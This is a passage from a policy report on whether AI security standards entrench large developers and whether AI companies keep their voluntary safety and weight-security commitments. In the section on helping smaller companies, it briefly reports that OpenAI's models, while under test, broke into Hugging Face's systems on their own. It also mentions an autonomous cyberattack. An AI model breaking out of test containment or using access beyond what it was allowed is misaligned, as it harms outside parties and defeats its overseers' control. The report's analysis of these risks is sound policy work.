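The British code of practice on AI cybersecurity is a better-documented example. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, the government added the code's last principle, on disposal, in response to feedback. This made the code stricter by giving developers one more stage of a model's life to secure. At a discussion the centre reported on, participants complained of consultation fatigue and asked officials to be clearer about how they would use feedback. ISO and IEC committees record a response to every comment on a draft but do not normally publish these records. Publishing them would make a company's influence much easier to trace.

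## Do security standards favour companies that are already large?

A security standard can shield established companies from competition even while it makes AI safer. It may impose fixed costs that a large company can easily absorb, or copy what one company already does. It may also give a few organisations control over testing, or require measures that a developer cannot take after publishing a model's weights. The compliance costs estimated so far are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Thresholds can spare small firms most of these costs, but they do much less about the other three problems.

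### What economists expect

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, "as a rule", acquired by an industry and run mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that an industry might seek rules from the state rather than money because it would have to share a subsidy with every new firm the subsidy attracted, whereas a rule can keep new firms out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

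However, Stigler argued that small firms often get better terms from regulation because they have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. Exemptions for small AI developers fit the same pattern.

An assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version from another economist, Sam Peltzman, who holds that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. American drug approval does this, because established companies can pay for trials more easily than small innovators. The milder version suits AI security better, since a rule on guarding model weights can serve the public regardless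 of who asked for it.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if they stay in business, whereas a firm that cuts its prices to ruin them loses money first and may never recover it. Salop and Scheffman wrote that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

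Their model has one large firm and many small ones that follow its price. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) by ΔMC and the large firm's average cost by ΔAC. The small firms produce less, so the price rises. If the large firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

where s measures how strongly the small firms' supply responds to price, and d how strongly customers' demand does. The large firm gains if Δp is greater than ΔAC. For example, if s and d are equal and the rule costs small firms $2 a unit, the price rises by $1, and the large firm gains as long as its own costs rise by less than $1. If customers can easily do without the product, d is large and the gain disappears.

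Many security duties impose fixed costs. A testing programme, for example, costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs* notes that the earlier theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it has little direct effect on prices. It protects a large firm mainly by driving a competitor out or deterring one from entering. Exits and abandoned plans to enter are therefore better evidence that a testing rule has harmed competition than complaints about cost.

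### An illustrative example

Suppose a standard requires every frontier developer to run a testing programme that costs $10 million a year, and legislators then exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With the exemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $30 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $510 million | 2% | 2% |
| $490 million | 2% | 0 |
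| $100 million | 10% | 0 |

Without the exemption, the smallest firm pays 300 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. With it, the firm just above the exemption threshold bears the heaviest burden, paying about 60 times the largest firm's share. A firm that grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue gains $20 million in sales but takes on a $10 million cost, so it may prefer to delay growing.

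Losing the exemption is awkward for a fast follower, a company that matches the leaders' models some months later at a lower price. It has thin margins, and it is likely to outgrow the exemption in the year of its first successful model, when its engineers are busiest. It could also sell itself to an incumbent, which can extend its existing testing programme to one more model at little cost. The exemption would then have protected the firm while it was small but encouraged it to sell once it became a serious competitor.

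If banks and ministries ask every supplier for the same test results, even the exempt $100 million firm will have to pay the 10% or lose those customers. Start-ups that build products on a large developer's model may pay part of the cost through higher prices. The exemption also creates a risk for the public, because nobody has to test the exempt firm's model. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

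The $500 million revenue threshold is realistic. California imposes extra duties on frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded this amount in the previous calendar year, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a draft federal bill of June 2026 uses the same figure and would probably affect only a few leading developers.

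In real accounts, the burden also depends on whether it is measured against revenue or expenses. Based on figures that the research group Epoch AI collected for 2025, a $10 million programme would have cost Anthropic about 0.2% of its revenue. It would have cost two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, about 14% and 19%, if their part-year figures held for the whole year. But these companies were spending far more than they earned. As a share of expenses, the programme would have cost about 2.4% for MiniMax, 1.6% for Z.ai and 0.1% for Anthropic. Investors already paying for losses on this scale could probably pay for testing as well.

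Some evidence from other industries suggests that compliance burdens mid-sized firms most. Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance tasks. For firms with around 500 employees, the share was 47% greater than for the smallest firms and 18% greater than for the largest. Legislators could ease the burden on growing AI developers by phasing duties in as revenue rises, or by paying for a company's first evaluation.

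### What compliance is likely to cost

Published estimates of the cost of complying with frontier AI rules are few and weak. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act as it then stood. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Even at $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $560,000, or 0.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no obvious reason to choose a method that gave a low figure. However, the estimates varied widely between models, and New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely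 with California*.

AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* reports that the same method gave estimates of 280 to 1,140 hours for a proposed federal reporting rule, compared with an official estimate of 333. The institute concluded that officials systematically underestimate such costs. That may be so, but its figures are guesses by three language models, not measurements, and one of the three was below the official estimate.

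European estimates differ even more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of the strictest duties then under discussion at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a general-purpose model. The non-profit used this result to argue for stricter rules. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a much higher figure, up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. That figure dates from 2021, when the Commission's proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence of frontier developers' costs.

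Estimates in working hours leave out the costs of computing power for tests and of strong defences for model weights. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that good tests of models' hacking skills were becoming prohibitively expensive because of the computing power they use. A company that had to keep out foreign intelligence services might need secure buildings, special hardware and guards, which could cost far more than writing reports.

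*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues, with chips making up half to two-thirds of development costs. A $10 million testing programme would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run. For a company trying to reach the frontier, access to chips is therefore a much higher barrier than compliance. The same programme would add a larger percentage to the costs of a follower that has found a cheaper way to train.

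AI may also make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to run safety tests, write reports and track changes in the law. They propose that some rules should take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work below a set cost, which would reduce the advantage of having a large legal department. They accept that software can't provide physical security at a data centre, so the most demanding protections for model weights would stay expensive.

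### Rules modelled on what one company already does

If a committee turns a leading developer's method into a requirement, other developers have to change their practices while the leader carries on as before. Salop and Scheffman described this case, in which the standard costs its sponsor almost nothing. For example, if a standard required developers to keep model weights in data centres they own, Google could comply easily. A start-up that rents its computers could not, even if it encrypted the weights so well that the data centre's owner couldn't read them.

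Rinehart quotes Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as defending it by saying that it would not require many changes from what most AI companies already do. This is a good answer to the charge that the law is burdensome, but it also means that complying would cost established companies less than it would cost a newcomer that has to build the same procedures from nothing. Copying good practice can still help the newcomer, because it gets a tested procedure without paying to invent it.

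Drafters can avoid much of the problem by specifying a result and letting companies choose the method. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly does this by accepting equivalent security measures. But results are harder to check than methods, and a small company may prefer a precise list of measures to a vague duty that it needs a lawyer to interpret.

### Control over who may test and certify

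If a company needs a certificate to sell a model, whoever issues the certificates controls entry to the market. The June 2026 federal draft would let a government centre authorise independent organisations to audit frontier developers, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The rules for authorising auditors would then matter as much as the standard itself.

There may be few auditors to authorise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a rigorous audit needs "deep, secure access to non-public information", and few organisations have both the skills and the secure facilities. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. If large developers book the best evaluators a year ahead, a new company may have to wait, and a few months' delay can use up most of the useful life of a fast follower's model. A leader loses less because customers keep paying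 for its existing model during a delay.

A certifier could also favour incumbents by being too lenient with them, even if it turned no newcomers away. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Hassabis took as his model, has been criticised as too gentle with large firms. A former head of enforcement said that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", it applied the label to none, although a consultancy that advises securities litigators identified at least 13 that deserved it.

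### What open-weight developers cannot do after release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't switch off other people's copies, restore safeguards they have removed or see what they use the model for. A standard that requires any of these things effectively bans open release, whatever the developer's size.

The choice of wording has already mattered in California, where SB 1047, the bill the governor vetoed in 2024, required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. Its successor, SB 53, dropped that duty along with annual outside audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which legislators drew on for SB 53, warned that developers of open models may lack information about the harm their models cause downstream, and suggested that other ways of monitoring the market may be necessary. In Europe, the code of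 practice exempts open-source developers from its transparency chapter unless their model poses a systemic risk, according to interface, a European think tank.

Some rules put developers that publish their model weights at a disadvantage, but others don't. Protecting weights from theft costs these developers less than it costs others, because they only need to guard a model until its release. Some of them are also very large companies, such as Nvidia.

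The reasons for testing open-weight models strictly before release don't justify imposing a shutdown duty on a model that gives criminals nothing beyond what they can already download. A standard based on how much extra risk a release creates would avoid that mistake, and an open-weight developer could meet it.

Stricter rules would also deprive defenders of useful models. Hugging Face said it had turned to a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because American models' safeguards got in the way, according to one of the stories Kahn listed in July 2026.

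### Measured effects of other rules

The best evidence that a protective rule can concentrate a market comes from European privacy law. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites through 2018, the year the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. They recorded which outside vendors each site used for advertising, video, visitor statistics and similar services.

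| | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of vendors, all types | Down 15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Market concentration, all types | Up 17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | Up 25% | Up 6% |

Websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained the most market share. The effect lasted longest in advertising, which regulators had watched most closely. Consent requests to users did not explain the effect, so the websites themselves must have preferred large vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a large vendor may offer a better product or lower legal risk.

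Security standards could also favour large companies in AI. A hospital that is liable for its suppliers' security may choose Microsoft because nobody will blame the hospital for that choice. Thresholds that exempt smaller companies would not prevent this, because the pressure comes from customers.

A security standard may not have as large an effect as the GDPR did. The GDPR restricted the sharing of personal data, which was the vendors' business, whereas a security standard lets customers use any model that meets it. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the recovery may have happened only because website owners stopped worrying about fines. The study did not measure prices. Its long-run figures are also less certain than those for the first week, because the use of vendors had already been growing for years.

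Another GDPR study, which O'Keefe and Frazier cite, found that the law led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to leave. Many apps are made by small teams that may be unable to afford any legal costs. Frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars, so the study is a poor guide to how many of them would leave the market because of a security standard. It is more relevant to small companies that adapt existing models, if a standard covers them.

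### Who gains between countries

American developers have an advantage when testing starts with the US government. Kahn points out that if the compulsory US test Hassabis proposed came into force, other governments might come to rely on its results, as many rely on the US drug regulator. Engineers at Mistral or Sakana AI will probably learn less about the tests in the White House framework than engineers at OpenAI, because the tests are classified and OpenAI helped to review the framework.

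European companies face the AI Act in their home market, so they cannot avoid its costs by selling elsewhere. But they know its procedures well, and if the EU's standards spread, they will have worked with them first. Their larger disadvantage is a lack of money. *Sovereign by necessity?* sets out training costs that exceed most national budgets for AI, and no change to a security standard would alter that.

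Japan belongs to the G7, and its companies have a long record in the Hiroshima process, but companies elsewhere in Asia can be less well placed. Those based in China can't file a Hiroshima report, so a buyer that required one would exclude them without testing their models. That might be justified for a defence ministry worried about espionage, but for a supermarket choosing a chatbot it would mostly protect the remaining suppliers from competition.

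Governments outside the G7 have the least say in these standards, although they may gain the most because they can adopt a finished standard without paying for its development. For a small country, however, the tests may not cover what matters there, such as whether safeguards work in the local language. Kahn notes that China is offering these governments an alternative through its World AI Cooperation Organization. That offer will look more attractive if the G7's standards appear to protect American suppliers.

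### How standards can help smaller companies

A common standard would help companies with few lawyers most, provided governments withdraw the separate rules it is meant to replace. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and international rules for frontier AI and found that they differ in which companies, models and risks they cover. Deadlines for reporting an incident also vary, with 72 hours under the RAISE Act and a sliding scale in California and the EU.

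Smaller companies also suffer when a leading company's security is weak. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models, they broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own, Axios reported. A standard requiring OpenAI to contain its tests properly would have burdened a very large company to benefit a much smaller one.

Having no rules at all may suit incumbents even better. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* observes that a handful of companies control frontier models and depend on chip and cloud computing markets that are already concentrated. Neither form of concentration depends on a security standard. Without a standard, a cautious customer has to judge suppliers by reputation, which a new company lacks. A certificate from a respected auditor would let the newcomer prove that its defences are as good as Google's.

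Standards could promote competition directly. In its commentary on the Evian proposals, Brookings suggested that governments use the companies' offer to ask for more, including access to computing power and connections for outside developers. No G7 text has taken up this idea. The companies that proposed common standards at Evian wanted uniform rules and would have less reason to support it.

These arguments are convincing on fixed costs, which a well-placed threshold and a single set of rules can keep low. They are less convincing on rules that copy an incumbent's methods or leave testing to a few firms, because a common standard would spread those faults to every country that adopted it.

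### Competition law when rivals agree

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually tolerate joint standards, which often help customers, but examine them more closely when competitors use them to exclude others from the market. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturers could be liable, even though many governments routinely adopted the association's code into law.

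Companies that lobby a government directly are generally immune from antitrust claims, even if they want a rule that would hurt their rivals. An AI developer therefore takes less legal risk when it asks the G7 for a requirement than when it agrees on the same requirement with its competitors. The European Commission's guidelines favour standards that are voluntary, developed openly and available to everyone on fair terms. A closed group of developers would find it harder to rely on those guidelines.

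An agreement to slow development is legally riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down together, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The subscribers argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they accept that each company may slow down by itself.

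The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that these include Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Executives can praise the same idea in public without having made an agreement, so the plaintiffs will have to prove that they made one.

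Legal uncertainty discourages AI developers from cooperating on security as well as on slowing development. US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and did not seek views on new ones until February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust worries for the lack of joint work on security. A proposal from the research centre ICLE would protect collaborations whose members together hold no more than 20% of the market, or 25% for research. The leading developers would probably exceed both limits, so the proposal would mainly help smaller companies.

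Opinion is divided on whether antitrust law needs to change. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors in November whether existing principles can identify genuine safety cooperation or whether agencies need to give clearer guidance. Guidance would be enough for exchanging warnings about attacks, since companies can do this without discussing prices or release dates. A joint slowdown is harder to accommodate because it gives competitors that are behind time to catch up, so the companies taking part have a strong reason to want rules that hold those competitors back as well. If governments ever permit a joint slowdown, they should decide its length and terms themselves.

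### Telling a justified cost from protection

A security rule can be necessary and also convenient for established companies, so its supporters' motives are weak evidence of whether it is justified. Evidence about its effects would be more useful.

| Evidence | Suggests a justified cost | Suggests protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated attacks before and after the rule | Attackers succeed less often at firms that comply | No improvement |
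| Other ways to comply | Auditors accept any method that works as well | Only an incumbent's method passes |
| Changes at the companies that asked for the rule | They have to improve their own defences | They already complied |
| Waiting times and pass rates for certificates | Similar for models of similar risk | Worse for new companies |
| Open and closed models | Stricter duties match a measured extra risk | Stricter duties apply whatever the risk |
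| Companies near a threshold | They keep growing past it | They stop below it or sell to a larger firm |

None of these signs is enough by itself. A company may already comply with a rule because it took security seriously before others did. There are also too few frontier developers for reliable statistics, and a company in a fast-moving market may fail for reasons unrelated to regulation. Records of individual cases would help more than statistics. Governments could require developers to report what they spend on each duty, starting before a standard takes effect, and require certifiers to publish their waiting times and reasons for refusal.

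## Do companies keep the security commitments they help to write?

AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and wrote policies to carry them out. Most leading developers have kept their promises to publish something, such as a safety policy, but several signatories have not. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they have kept their promises to protect model weights, because the companies publish too little about that protection. Some have also loosened their own rules about when they would stop building or releasing a model.

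### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the White House's wording. A company earned a point only if documents the company itself had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

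The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They may keep their commitments better than the other signatories, or they may just have more staff to document what they do.

The overall scores overstate how well some companies kept their commitments. One commitment concerns watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and companies whose AI systems produced neither received full marks for it by default. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way.

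The scores for protecting model weights were much lower. This commitment had three indicators:

| What companies promised | Companies whose documents showed it |
| --- | --- |
| Keep weights in a secure environment | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Limit access to people whose jobs require it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Anthropic |

The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which gets no points in the text but all three points in the score table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

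A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, which is different from finding poor security. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and it was not the one on weights. The scoring was also strict. Anthropic got no point for limiting access because its policy described tools for managing access without specifically mentioning weights. OpenAI and Google got no point for insider threats, yet four months after the cut-off date both told the OECD that they had a dedicated team. They could have set up these teams in the meantime, but more likely they had not written about them before. Some signatories do little or no model development, so a zero is even weaker evidence about their security.

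In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described what is evidently the same study as finding that companies had shown "the lowest commitment to model weight security efforts". An official who read only that sentence would wrongly think that researchers had examined the companies' defences.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

In Seoul, companies promised to publish a document by a fixed date, which is easier to check. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and the number later rose to 20. They pledged to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of 10 February 2025 and to take measures to secure model weights, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

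Each framework was supposed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies' strongest promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

The research organisation METR, which tests what AI models can do, tracked the results in early 2025 in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

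| Result | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (as a draft) |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

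Six or eight of the 20 companies broke the promise, depending on how one counts IBM and Samsung. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework 16 months after the deadline. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models give a framework to the AI Office. It signed the Paris Call later, in November 2026.

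SaferAI, the non-profit that also advised the OECD on its questionnaire, produced the fullest review of the 12 frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores covered only what each framework committed the company to do. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

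The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so a low score does not mean that a company did nothing. They calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best provision on each point would score 54%. Most of the companies could therefore promise far more by adopting provisions that already exist. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third, but this result calls for caution because SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

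Scores for security against theft depended heavily on the criterion. Amazon scored highest for describing its defences, with 74%, because its description ran to nearly three pages and named its encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI got 40% each, Meta 10% and xAI 0%. G42 and Google DeepMind did well on a separate criterion, how strong the defences had to be, while OpenAI got only 10%. Google DeepMind did well because it used RAND's security levels. No company scored more than 25% on whether outsiders would verify that the defences were sufficient.

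Companies also don't always act as their frameworks suggest they will. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing its test results.

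### Company ratings in 2026

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. It used public documents and a questionnaire, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

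Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The table shows some of the companies' grades beside the earlier scores. The columns measure different things (published evidence, written commitments and expert opinion), so results should be compared only within a column.

| Developer | White House commitments, to December 2024 | Weight security alone | Safety framework, 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
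| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 33% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% | 18% | Not rated |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 18% | Not rated |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | 21% | D+ |
| Cohere | 43% | 0% | 8% | Not rated |
| xAI | Did not sign | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Did not sign | None published | F |

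The grades of OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai fell compared with the previous edition, and Meta's rose. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that previous edition in December.

In the area that includes outside testing, the index gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each and failed Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The experts thought OpenAI had the broadest range of tests. But they found that almost no company lets independent reviewers check its own evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It acknowledged that testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which means staff could have been using a dangerous model before testing was complete.

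The institute left the protection of model weights out of the index because companies rarely disclose anything about it. The most prominent rating of AI companies' safety therefore cannot help a government learn whose models a foreign intelligence service could steal.

Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own campaigns. Companies get credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. A company could refuse to do either and still be very secure.

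### How companies changed their own rules

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft before going further. The company called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause, alone if necessary.

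On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, Anthropic kept its existing security protections but moved RAND's Security Level 4 to its list of recommendations for the industry. That level is meant to stop states from stealing model weights.

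In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- **Thresholds turned out to be ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived.
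- **Governments had not followed.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade others to act, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **One company could not meet the highest requirements alone.** It cited RAND's view that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

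The last reason on Anthropic's list is weaker than it looks, because RAND's remark concerns Level 5 and Anthropic gave up a Level 4 requirement. Level 4 may also be too expensive for a company whose rivals don't attempt it, but that is a separate argument about cost and competition.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. He said some of them believe safety commitments from AI companies are now worthless, and he asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

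Williams and Freund were more sympathetic. They pointed out that since its second version the policy had contained an escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. The old commitment was therefore weaker than most people believed, though they added that Anthropic had failed to correct that impression. They thought it was better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honor.

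However, Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards that it could relax if others did not match them, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if others do so first or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the model is extremely capable and the report has significant redactions. They argue that a company which believes only collective action will work should push harder for regulation. Anthropic did publish a proposal for binding federal rules that June.

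Other developers have also loosened their commitments. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled its earlier pledges to pause, and that Meta had weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

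These changes are hard to reconcile with what the same four companies signed in Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy a model above the thresholds, and made no exception for competition. A company can avoid openly breaking this promise by setting its thresholds very high or defining risk relative to what rivals have already released. No institution is responsible for deciding whether that is good enough.

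### Why compliance is hard to see, and what confidential audit could add

Stelling and colleagues describe how a company that has strong defences but says little about them looks the same from outside as one that has promised a great deal and done little of it. Reading more documents will not distinguish them, because each company decides what goes into its documents.

Some secrecy is justified, because details such as which software raises the alarm when someone copies the weights would help a thief.

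But this does not justify withholding all security details. Amazon took little risk in naming its encryption standards, since good encryption remains secure even when an attacker knows the method. Wang and colleagues point out that for each of the three indicators for weight security, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal their weights.

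An audit can cover what a company should not publish. A confidential audit of weight security could work like this:

1. A standard specifies the kind of attacker that the defences must stop.
2. An approved auditor inspects the developer's systems on site, interviews staff and stages attacks.
3. The auditor gives the full report to the developer and to a government agency, and both keep it secret.
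4. The developer publishes the auditor's name, the date, which systems the audit covered, the level it tested and the result.

American accountants already do something similar for cloud companies. They write a detailed security report, called SOC 2, which customers normally read under a confidentiality agreement. They can also issue a short public version, called SOC 3.

Some AI developers have committed to outside security reviews. OpenAI's framework calls for independent security audits once a model reaches its "High" capability level. Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the required person had signed a report without checking whether a thief could get in.

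Neither the final EU code nor ETSI's standard specifies a level of protection for developers to meet. Without an agreed level, an auditor can only check that a developer did what it said it would do, and the developer that promised least will find it easiest to pass.

Confidential audits have their own risks. The auditor's files would be valuable to a thief, and the public would have to trust an auditor whom the developer may be paying. A developer could also pass an audit that covered only its best-defended data centre. Publishing the scope of each audit would help with this last problem, and a government agency could repeat some audits to check whether the private auditors were too lenient.

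### What this means for standards built on promises

Voluntary promises have had some effect. Anthropic says that its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then required developers to have such frameworks. Wang and colleagues caution that nobody can tell how much of this the companies would have done anyway.

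Companies have best kept the security commitments they could afford. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could put in place at reasonable cost, but dropped its far more expensive commitment to stop states from stealing its model weights. A standards body that wants protection against states will therefore have to look beyond company commitments, for example to RAND or national security agencies.

Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival does are especially dangerous in a shared standard, because the least careful company can then lower security for all of them. A common minimum would address Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, but only if rivals could not opt out, which is a reason to put the minimum into law or government contracts.

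Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role, and be followed after about six months by a public report on what the company did. The reporting requirement would have been easy to add to the Paris Call.

It is hard to make companies' own promises enforceable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives a developer a reason to follow its framework, but also a reason to promise less in the next version. Developers can revise their frameworks often, as Anthropic did when it changed its policy three more times in the three months after February 2026. A legislature can limit how far developers weaken their promises by specifying what every framework must contain, including the level of protection for the model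 weights.

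## Could a body founded by the companies set international standards?

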